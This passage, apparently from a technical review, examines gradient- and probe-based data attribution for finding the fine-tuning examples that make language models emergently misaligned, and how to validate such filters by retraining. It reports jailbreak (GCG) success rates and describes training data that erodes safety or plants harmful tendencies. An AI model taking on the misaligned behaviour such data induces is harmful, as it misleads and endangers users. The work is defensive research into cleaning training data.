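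They did not retrain either model on filtered code. The AUC measures whether the scores agree with the labels, but the method with the better AUC can be the worse filter, as Paulo and colleagues found with their half-and-half dataset. Some insecure examples may contribute little to misalignment, and ranking them low would be correct but would reduce the AUC.

### Gradients from a different model

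A developer could save work by reusing scores from another model, but for bad advice this loses much of the accuracy. Paulo and colleagues computed scores with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Rank correlations between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and some were negative on career and educational advice. Runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

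Retraining confirmed that the scores transfer only partly. Removing the examples that another model's scores ranked highest usually left OLMo less misaligned than removing the lowest-ranked ones, but the gap was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes, and transfer between two models could work better in one direction than the other.

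Reddy and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, in which they kept the model that computes the gradients and changed only the source of the harmful answers in the query. The AUC for the misaligned Mistral model fell slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832, when the answers came from Qwen. The AUC for the misaligned Qwen model fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when the answers came from Mistral.

An AUC of 0.247 is worse than chance. Secure code scored higher than insecure code in about three-quarters of pairs, so a developer who removed the top-ranked examples would mostly delete secure code. The query should therefore consist of answers from the model under investigation.

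Small models stand in for large ones better when the behavior is ordinary text prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Across the datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model rose and fell much like those of a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. The patterns often matched well even on test sets where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest model, which used 370 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter model, failed to match its pattern on two question-answering test sets.

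They also used TRAK scores from small image classifiers to predict how changes to its training data would affect the largest one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with models a thousand times smaller.

These results do not carry over easily to misalignment. Khaddaj and colleagues trained both models from scratch on the same data, so they differed mainly in size. The models Paulo and colleagues compared had also been trained on different data before fine-tuning, and may have started with different tendencies for bad advice to reinforce. A small model may also not become misaligned at all, as Drake and Eberstadt found with insecure code.

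### Filtering Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues also filtered Tulu 3, a large and mostly harmless dataset. They used gradients from a small stand-in model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen, which processed the dataset in about an hour. For the query, they grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, into clusters. They then compared each training example with the cluster averages and removed the highest-scoring 20%, leaving a dataset they call SafeTulu.

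To test it, they trained four larger models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, averaged over three training runs. The baseline from He and colleagues ranks examples by their similarity to harmful responses minus their similarity to safe ones.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
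|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest success rate for every model. It also did best against an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, but there it improved on the full dataset by only 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of knowledge, math and coding mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models. These results are good evidence that heavily compressed gradients from a small model can improve a real dataset.

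The comparison with the judge is weaker than it looks because, at a 20% cut, the judge baseline was probably close to random removal. The judge gave each example a whole number from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The baseline removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every math, coding and science subset, as one would expect if only about 5% of Tulu 3 had scored above zero and random draws from the rest had filled the quota.

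They varied the size of the cut for Llama 3.2 1B, and the results fit this explanation.

| Share removed | Attack success, gradients | Attack success, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

At cuts of 5% and 10%, gradients and the judge's scores perform within the margin of error of each other. Gradients do better only at larger cuts, where the judge's scores no longer rank the examples usefully.

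Using gradients to remove 40% of the data was no better than removing nothing, possibly because the filter also removes examples that teach safety. It deleted about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two safety-training datasets within Tulu 3, including a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. A query made only of unsafe responses also matches their subject, so refusals on the same subject can score highly.

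Other deleted examples look unrelated to safety. In one math subset, deleted examples were 1.7 times as likely as the others to contain Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such examples may weaken safety, but they have not tested this by removing only those examples.

This trial also seems to conflict with their finding that gradients could not trace insecure code until a model was misaligned, because the stand-in model here had never become misaligned. They suggest that general safety degradation is a more direct effect than the link between insecure code and harmful opinions, so it depends less on the particular model. SafeTulu's success therefore doesn't show that a small, unmodified model could trace emergent misalignment.

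### Probes as a cheaper alternative

Several of the methods above avoid gradients by using a probe, a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes responses with a given behavior from those without it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with influence functions. Its vector filter averages a layer's activations over a training example and takes the dot product with a direction for evil behavior. The projection difference first subtracts the activations of the model's own answer to the same prompt, so an example scores highly only if it is more evil than that answer.

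They also propose a hybrid called Concept Influence. It keeps the training gradients and the EK-FAC curvature but builds the query by differentiating the strength of the evil direction in the model's activations, rather than the loss on harmful answers.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

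The times for the two gradient methods exclude estimating the curvature matrix, so the full difference is larger. However, Kowal and colleagues processed uncompressed gradients one example at a time. An efficient gradient method adds only a backward pass to the forward pass, so it should take around three times as long as a vector filter, rather than twenty.

For the accuracy test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples each method selected, retrained the model and had a judge rate from 0 to 100 how evil its answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The two activation methods beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training examples resemble the evil answers. On the math mistakes, the vector filter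 sometimes failed completely, presumably because wrong arithmetic barely activates a direction for evil.

Selecting data made an especially large difference for insecure code. Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the full mixture and about 10 after training on a small subset with high influence. On Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction, and insecure code caused no misalignment.

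Kowal and colleagues give an example of influence functions going wrong. The query was an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. They built each query from the one to five most evil answers but, unlike Paulo and colleagues, did not center it by subtracting harmless answers to the same questions. Testing influence functions with a centered query would show whether the weakness lies in the method or in the query.

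Scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on insecure code, opinions and math mistakes. Both methods use the same kind of training gradients and curvature and differ only in the query. Changing the query therefore altered the ranking more than changing the random seed did in Paulo and colleagues' work. A developer may gain more from improving the query than from storing more values per example.

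Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports another success for probes, on a behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B normally refuses harmful requests, but after training on preference data it often complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The data contains 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses, and the training makes the accepted ones more likely.

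Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. They built a probe by averaging the difference in activations between the complying answers and the refusals, then ranked the training pairs by how well the difference between each pair's two responses matched the probe. The gradient method was LESS, adapted to preference pairs, with a query built from the same 150 prompts. The judge rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

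Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than with the gradient method or the judge. But those two did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring cost about $30 for the probe (12 H100-hours), about $320 for the gradients (128 H100-hours), and $500 in fees for the judge. The probe's figure excludes the work of building it, but the gradient query used the same prompts.

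LESS normally uses four checkpoints. If Goodfire did the same, each checkpoint took about 32 hours, 2.7 times as long as the probe. That is close to the ratio expected from the compute a backward pass requires. Much of the tenfold difference would then come from repeating the calculation at several checkpoints.

The task also suits a probe because the top-ranked pairs contain the behavior itself, with an accepted response that complies with a harmful request and a rejected one that refuses. The gradients came from an adapter trained on a random 5% of the pairs, and Goodfire does not report whether that adapter had learned to comply. If it had not, the gradient method was at a disadvantage unrelated to projection.

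Probes do well when the training examples show the behavior or something close to it, as in the financial-advice mixture, where the harmful examples openly give bad advice. When the examples look unrelated to the behavior, gradients seem more reliable, but the evidence comes mainly from the math mistakes.

### When no small set of examples is responsible

Every attribution method produces a ranking, even if removing the top examples would change nothing. Rosser and Lee showed this by fine-tuning an early version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and studying seven habits the model displayed afterwards, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an argument. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples as ranked by EK-FAC, a probe, an activation method or a judge. This clearly worked better than removing examples at random for only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

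One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model say it less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold text either. Training only on coding problems brought out all the habits except refusal, though some more weakly.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out that persona. Emergent misalignment may partly work the same way, since a random 5% of the bad advice caused as much misalignment as all of it. But harmless data does not bring out emergent misalignment, so a developer can remove it by deleting all the harmful data, even if no single example matters much.

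### What the trials say about each shortcut

The table lists the choices behind the gradient scores in each trial. Retraining on data selected by the scores tests whether the scores predict a change in behavior, while comparing them with labels tests only whether they separate known groups.

| Trial | Parameters | Values kept | Curvature | Query | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, bad advice | Trained rank-32 adapters | 256 per module | None, or EK-FAC | Centered answers | Retraining, 12 runs |
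| Kowal and colleagues, four datasets | Attention layers | All | EK-FAC | One to five harmful answers | Retraining |
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Last four blocks | 64 per layer | None | Average over harmful answers | Labels |
| Reddy and colleagues, Tulu 3 | Last four blocks of a 0.6B model | 64 per layer | None | Clusters of unsafe responses | Retraining, 3 runs |
| Goodfire, preference data | Stand-in rank-128 adapter | 8,192 | None | 150 pairs | Retraining |

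No two rows differ in only one choice, so the trials cannot show how much accuracy each shortcut loses. The four blocks, the rank-one storage, the missing curvature or the uncentered query could have lowered Qwen's AUC, which was 0.604. Full gradients might also do no better.

Paulo and colleagues come closest to measuring how much approximation worsens results. Their cosine scores use projected gradients without curvature, while EK-FAC in the same software normally uses uncompressed gradients. The two filtered almost equally well, so projecting the gradients and omitting curvature together apparently did little harm on this data. But both scores cover only the trained adapters at the last checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of using a stand-in adapter or fewer blocks.

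Only Kowal and colleagues have directly tested leaving out layers on misalignment data. They compared influence scores computed from all layers with scores computed from a subset. Even when they used only every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings, though it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for medical advice and math mistakes. They spread the layers they kept over the whole network, so this result does not support using only the last four blocks.

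### Why leaving out curvature cost so little

Li and colleagues found that removing the curvature correction cut the LDS on GPT-2 from 0.312 to 0.058, so the small loss on bad advice needs an explanation.

The test is coarse, but that is probably not the reason. Suppose that the effects of examples add up and that scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution. Then the average true effect of the top-scoring fifth of examples is proportional to the correlation between scores and effects, and the LDS is roughly proportional to it too. A fivefold difference in LDS should therefore mean a fivefold difference in the effect of filtering, which 12 retraining runs per ranking would probably be enough to detect.

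A more likely reason is that the bad-advice examples are so similar. Write the gradient of example i as

g_i = a_i m + r_i

where m is a direction that all the examples share, such as giving short career advice, and r_i is the rest. Its dot product with the query is a_i (q · m) + q · r_i. Curvature is high along m, so an inverse curvature matrix mostly removes the first term. Take q · m = 2, and two examples with q · r_i of 0.3 and 0.5. If a_i is 5 for both, their scores are 10.3 and 10.5, and removing the shared part leaves the order unchanged. If a_i is 5 for one and 4 for the other, the scores are 10.3 and 8.5, and removing the shared part reverses the order. Wikipedia passages vary much more in subject and style than bad career advice does, so curvature has more to correct.

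Centering the query has some of the same effect. Paulo and colleagues subtracted aligned answers from misaligned ones, which made q · m small, so a_i hardly mattered. The GPT-2 queries were ordinary passages with nothing subtracted. Also, only Paulo and colleagues used cosines, which ignore gradient length.

This explanation does not account for every result. The method from He and colleagues also subtracts safe responses from unsafe ones, yet it did worse on Tulu 3 than Reddy and colleagues' uncentered clusters. In the revenge example, influence functions still matched legal terms despite using curvature. Curvature shrinks directions that are common in the training data, and a topic that only a few examples share with the query is not common.

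The finding that leaving out curvature worsens results only slightly may therefore not hold for a mixed dataset with a few thousand harmful examples. A developer could test this by scoring such a dataset with centered and uncentered queries, each with and without curvature, and retraining on the data that remains after filtering by each ranking. All four rankings could use the same stored gradients.

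## Checking the scores before removing data

A developer can test influence scores in stages before deleting any data. The earlier checks each take a few minutes to a few hours on one GPU, and they can reveal a faulty projection or a poor query before the developer spends days retraining on filtered data.

### Comparing projected with exact scores

The first check is whether compression has changed the ranking. The developer keeps the full query gradient in memory and goes through about 3,000 random training examples, computing the exact and projected cosines for each example before discarding its gradient. This takes about eight minutes at six gradients per second, the rate Xia and colleagues reached with a 7-billion-parameter model.

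Repeating the projection with a new random matrix shows how much of the ranking is due to chance. If the exact cosines vary between examples with a standard deviation of σ, and the projection error has a standard deviation of e, then

correlation between projected and exact scores ≈ σ / √(σ² + e²)

correlation between two projections ≈ σ² / (σ² + e²)

With σ at 0.02, keeping 8,192 values gives correlations of 0.88 and 0.77, and keeping 57,344 gives 0.98 and 0.96. Similar examples have similar projection errors, so a single matrix can by chance make a small group of harmful examples look better than it is. Using three or four matrices makes this easier to notice. A developer who plans to delete the top 5% should also compare the top 5% from each set of scores directly, since the overall correlation can be high even when there are mistakes near the cutoff.

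Passing this check means only that the projected scores are about as good as the exact ones, which may themselves be wrong.

### Planting examples with a known effect

For the second check, the developer takes examples known to cause the behavior, adds them to the fine-tuning data, trains the model again, and looks at where they rank. The model has to train on them because fitting an example shrinks its gradient. Unseen examples would have larger gradients and be easier to find. Bad advice that has already misaligned the same base model is a natural choice for these examples.

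Each planted example needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject and of similar length. If good career advice ranks as high as bad career advice, the scores reflect the subject rather than the harm. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the AUC of random scores has a standard error of about 0.013, so even a weak signal would be detectable.

Some planted examples may rank low even when the scores are right, because other examples affected the model more. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that most affected an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions. One more training step on a sentence that stated the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52% on average, while a step on the sentences their method ranked highest raised it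 by 0.90%. The planted examples therefore needn't fill the top of the list, but they should rank clearly above their harmless counterparts.

### Retraining on filtered data

Only retraining shows whether deleting the top-scored examples changes the model. In separate sets of runs, the developer removes the top-scored fraction of the data, the bottom-scored fraction, and a random fraction of the same size. The random runs are necessary because removing data also shortens training. Li and colleagues point out that comparing with a model trained on the full dataset mixes the two effects, while models that lose equal amounts of data train for the same number of steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining bad advice to keep the number of steps constant, the results hardly changed.

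Misalignment varies between runs, so each kind of removal needs several seeds. Li and colleagues pair their runs. For each seed, every model starts from the same weights and sees its remaining examples in the same order, which cancels some of the variation.

The developer should also test the models on questions left out of the query. Paulo and colleagues built a query from half of their questions and got the same pattern on the full set, so reserving the other half for testing should lose little.

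Removing examples may have too small an effect to detect if many harmful ones remain. Training on only the top-ranked examples can be a more sensitive test. Kowal and colleagues found that training on the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture did.

### LDS and the tail-patch test

With a hundred or more retrained models, the developer can compute the LDS, which tests the scores across the whole dataset. The result depends on how much data each subset leaves out. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly, but was less accurate at 20% because the effects of examples no longer simply add up. The subsets should therefore leave out about as much as the developer plans to delete.

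The LDS can also be uninformative when harmful examples are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 examples cause all the misalignment. A random half contains 1,000 of them, give or take 22. If misalignment is proportional to their number and reaches 20% with the full dataset, the halves will differ by about 0.2 points, and the variation between seeds would hide that difference. Using the same starting weights and data order in every run would reduce that variation, and so would measuring the probability of fixed answers instead of counting misaligned ones.

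The tail-patch test, which Li and colleagues used for their largest models, doesn't require retraining from scratch. In the original version, Chang and colleagues took a query's ten highest-ranked examples and trained the finished model for one step on each, restarting from the finished model each time. They then averaged the rise in the probability of the query's answer. Li and colleagues trained on the top examples in a single batch instead, which is faster. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand because the original batches were too large for their hardware. To apply the test to misalignment, the developer can measure how probable harmful answers are relative to harmless answers to the same questions, and compare the effect of top-ranked batches with that of random ones.

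This test is closely related to the scores it checks, because a small training step changes the query loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the exact gradients. A good result is therefore mainly evidence that the projected scores still track that dot product.

Results may also change with more training steps. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient scores with the effects of training a finished model further. First-order scores were sometimes accurate, but became less so as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but surprisingly less accurate.

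### How much of the error comes from compression

The table gives the full results of the GPT-2 experiment in which Quirke and colleagues retrained the model 400 times. It also includes SOURCE, a method that falls between MAGIC and EK-FAC.

| Method | Part of training it uses | Gradients | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | Full | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments | Full | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | Full | 0.257 |
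| TrackStar | Final checkpoint | 1,024 values per module | 0.184 |

MAGIC gives every training example an adjustable weight and computes the derivative of the final query loss with respect to those weights. It saves enough of the training run to reconstruct each step, then works backward from the last step to the first. At each step, it calculates how a small change to the parameters would have affected the final loss, then uses this to calculate how much each example in the batch contributed to that loss.

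An example's effect on the final model also depends on the training that follows it. Suppose each later step halves any change that an example made to a parameter. An example in the last batch keeps its full effect, while one that appeared four steps earlier keeps a sixteenth. If the two have the same gradient at the final checkpoint, EK-FAC and TrackStar still give them the same score.

SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates this calculation. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that such methods, unlike influence functions, don't require training to have converged.

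TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for tracing facts, divides each gradient entry by the optimizer's estimate of that entry's typical size. It then projects the gradient from both sides, as LoGra does, applies a curvature correction, and scales the result to unit length.

EK-FAC doesn't compress gradients, so its lead of 0.073 over TrackStar roughly indicates how much TrackStar loses to compression. Compression could plausibly explain the whole lead. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, TrackStar's LDS rose from 0.134 to 0.262 when they stored sixteen times as many values, while EK-FAC reached 0.394. The loss may even exceed 0.073 if TrackStar's other corrections make up for part of it. But TrackStar trails MAGIC by 0.799, eleven times EK-FAC's lead, so removing compression would probably still leave it far below MAGIC.

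Part of the remaining gap comes from how the test works. Quirke and colleagues follow Ilyas and Engstrom in giving every retrained model the same starting weights and data order. MAGIC differentiates through a run with those same weights and order, so it can predict effects that depend on when an example appeared. A developer who will retrain with a new seed cares about the average effect over many runs. MAGIC's scores may also need to be averaged over several runs to predict that well.

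MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it must repeat most of that work for every query. But tracing misalignment requires only one query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that one backward pass through training can score any weighted sum of queries, so the developer can first combine all the sampled answers into one query.

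MAGIC also works with adapters. Ilyas and Engstrom reached an LDS of 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 1% of the data removed. Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned with rank-32 adapters on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity text. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

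A developer can check the compressed scores against MAGIC as a reference. MAGIC requires a reproducible training run in which small changes to the examples' weights have predictable effects. Standard training settings often need adjusting for this.

### Signs of failure

Examples that are long or have large gradients may dominate the ranking. The developer can detect this by checking whether the scores correlate with response length or gradient length, and by looking for examples that rank near the top for unrelated queries. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web texts using dot products, they often got long, irrelevant texts, and the tail-patch score was 0.04%. Scaling the gradients to unit length raised it to 1.95%. They had summed the loss over tokens, which favors long texts, whereas Xia and colleagues found that averaging it favors short ones.

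The top results may also share only wording or format with the query. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model wrongly answered that "Présent" was in English, and one of the top-ranked texts was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. To check for this in a misalignment query, the developer can build a second query from harmless answers to the same questions. If the same examples rank highest for both, the scores probably reflect the subject or wording.

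A keyword search is a useful baseline. On the web texts, its top ten results included a passage supporting the fact for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But its tail-patch score was only 0.83%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar. If gradient scores don't beat a keyword search on the tail-patch test, they are not worth the extra compute.

Chang and colleagues reduced matches based on format by including the query gradients in the curvature matrix, which shrinks the directions that the queries share. Harmful answers also share their harmfulness, and this method could shrink that too, so centering the query on harmless answers is safer for tracing misalignment.

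When one data source dominates the selection, the cause may be that influence scores for different queries are on different scales. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to select data for seven benchmarks. Influence scores for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were unusually high, so examples chosen for MMLU took up a large share of the selection. Yet training on the selected 10% gave an MMLU result of 64.7, compared with 64.9 for random data.

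Their remedy starts by subtracting the mean from each query's scores and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one query's scores have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.001, and another's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.004. An example scoring 0.011 on the first query is one standard deviation above average, and an example scoring 0.008 on the second is two above. Normalizing therefore ranks the second example higher, even though its raw score is lower.

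Finally, the ranking may change if the developer retrains the model with a different seed. Paulo and colleagues' correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds are a reasonable benchmark, and a much lower value suggests that the scores mostly reflect one run. Averaging scores across runs helps if the differences between runs are independent. If single runs correlate at 0.8, the averages of two separate sets of four runs should correlate at (4 × 0.8) / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 0.94.

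### Separating the features from the selection rule

A failed retraining test can mean that the gradient features are poor or that the developer used them badly. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the features separately from the way they are used, while choosing training data for five tasks.

They first kept the selection rule fixed and compared LESS gradients with a model's hidden states and with sentence embeddings. For each kind of feature, they ordered the data by closeness to the task, divided it into tenths, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each tenth. The loss on the task's example queries rose consistently with distance only when they used gradients. But a lower loss did not always mean better test results. In the closest tenth, sentence embeddings outperformed gradients on four of the five tasks.

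Next, they kept the gradients fixed and varied the selection rule. LESS's rule, which ranks examples by their highest similarity to any query, did worse than the others on three of the five tasks, possibly because its selections were close to only some of the queries. A round-robin rule, which cycles through the queries and adds the closest remaining example to each, did best for small selections. As the selections grew, random selection often did as well. With a different candidate dataset, gradient distance still predicted the loss, but no rule was consistently best.

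A developer tracing misalignment can make the same distinction by training a separate model on each tenth of the ranking. If misalignment falls steadily from the top tenth to the bottom but removing the top examples has no effect, the features contain useful information and the developer should change the rule or the size of the cut. If misalignment shows no trend across the tenths, a different way of combining the queries may still help, but changing the cutoff won't.

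### A plan for 100,000 examples

Suppose a model shaped like Llama 2 7B became misaligned during one epoch of training on 100,000 examples, with rank-32 adapters on all 224 matrices in its blocks. The plan below uses rough assumptions that the developer should replace with measurements:

- One GPU computes six gradients per second and trains at the same rate. A forward pass alone takes half as long.
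- The difference in misalignment between two paired runs has a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds.
- The developer wants to detect a reduction of at least 5 points from deleting 5% of the data.

The gradients cover only the trained adapters, which have 80 million parameters. At two bytes per value, storing them in full would take 160 MB per example, or 16 TB in total. Keeping 256 values for each of the 224 matrices leaves 57,344 values, which take 115 KB per example, or 11.5 GB in total.

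The developer builds a centered query from half of the test questions and keeps the other half for testing the retrained models. They can score the examples by cosine, with and without curvature, and use the planted examples to choose between the two.

| Step | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare exact and projected scores | 3,000 gradients ÷ 6 per second | 0.1 |
| Build the gradient store | 100,000 gradients ÷ 6 per second | 4.6 |
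| Plant 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples | Train on 102,000, then score these 2,000 and 10,000 others | 5.3 |
| Tail-patch test | 40 batches of 16, then 440 fixed answers after each | 0.4 |
| Retrain with four seeds | 3 kinds of removal × 4 runs × 4.4 hours | 53 |
| Retrain with eight more seeds | 3 kinds of removal × 8 runs × 4.4 hours | 106 |

The total is about 170 GPU-hours, or about $425 at the $2.50 per hour implied by Goodfire's costs. This excludes generating and judging the answers. The plan omits the LDS because random subsets would contain almost equal shares of any rare harmful data.

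The developer should stop before retraining if any of the first checks fails. Reasonable minimums are an 80% overlap between the top 5% by exact score and the top 5% by projected score, and an AUC of 0.7 for the planted examples, though both numbers are judgment calls. Top-ranked batches should also raise the probability of harmful answers more than random batches do. If only the overlap is too low, the developer can keep 1,024 values per matrix, which takes 46 GB, and try again.

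After four seeds, the developer compares the models trained without the top-ranked 5% of the data with those trained without a random 5%, and ends the test if the average reduction in misalignment is below 1 point. The standard error is 6/√4, or 3 points, so this rule would end the test about 9% of the time even if the true reduction were 5 points.

Otherwise, the developer runs the other eight seeds. The deletion passes if the average reduction is at least 2.2 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold for twelve pairs. The standard error is now 6/√12, or 1.7 points, so the reduction must be at least 3.8 points. A true 5-point reduction would pass both stages about seven times in ten. The early check can only stop the test, not pass the deletion, so it doesn't make a false success more likely.

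If the deletion fails, MAGIC can help explain why. Scoring the pooled query takes up to five times as long as training, or 23 GPU-hours. Retraining twelve times without MAGIC's top 5% of examples takes another 53 GPU-hours, and the developer can reuse the random-removal runs for comparison. If removing these examples lowers misalignment, the compressed scores probably caused the failure. If it works no better than random removal, the developer should stop looking for a small set of examples to delete.
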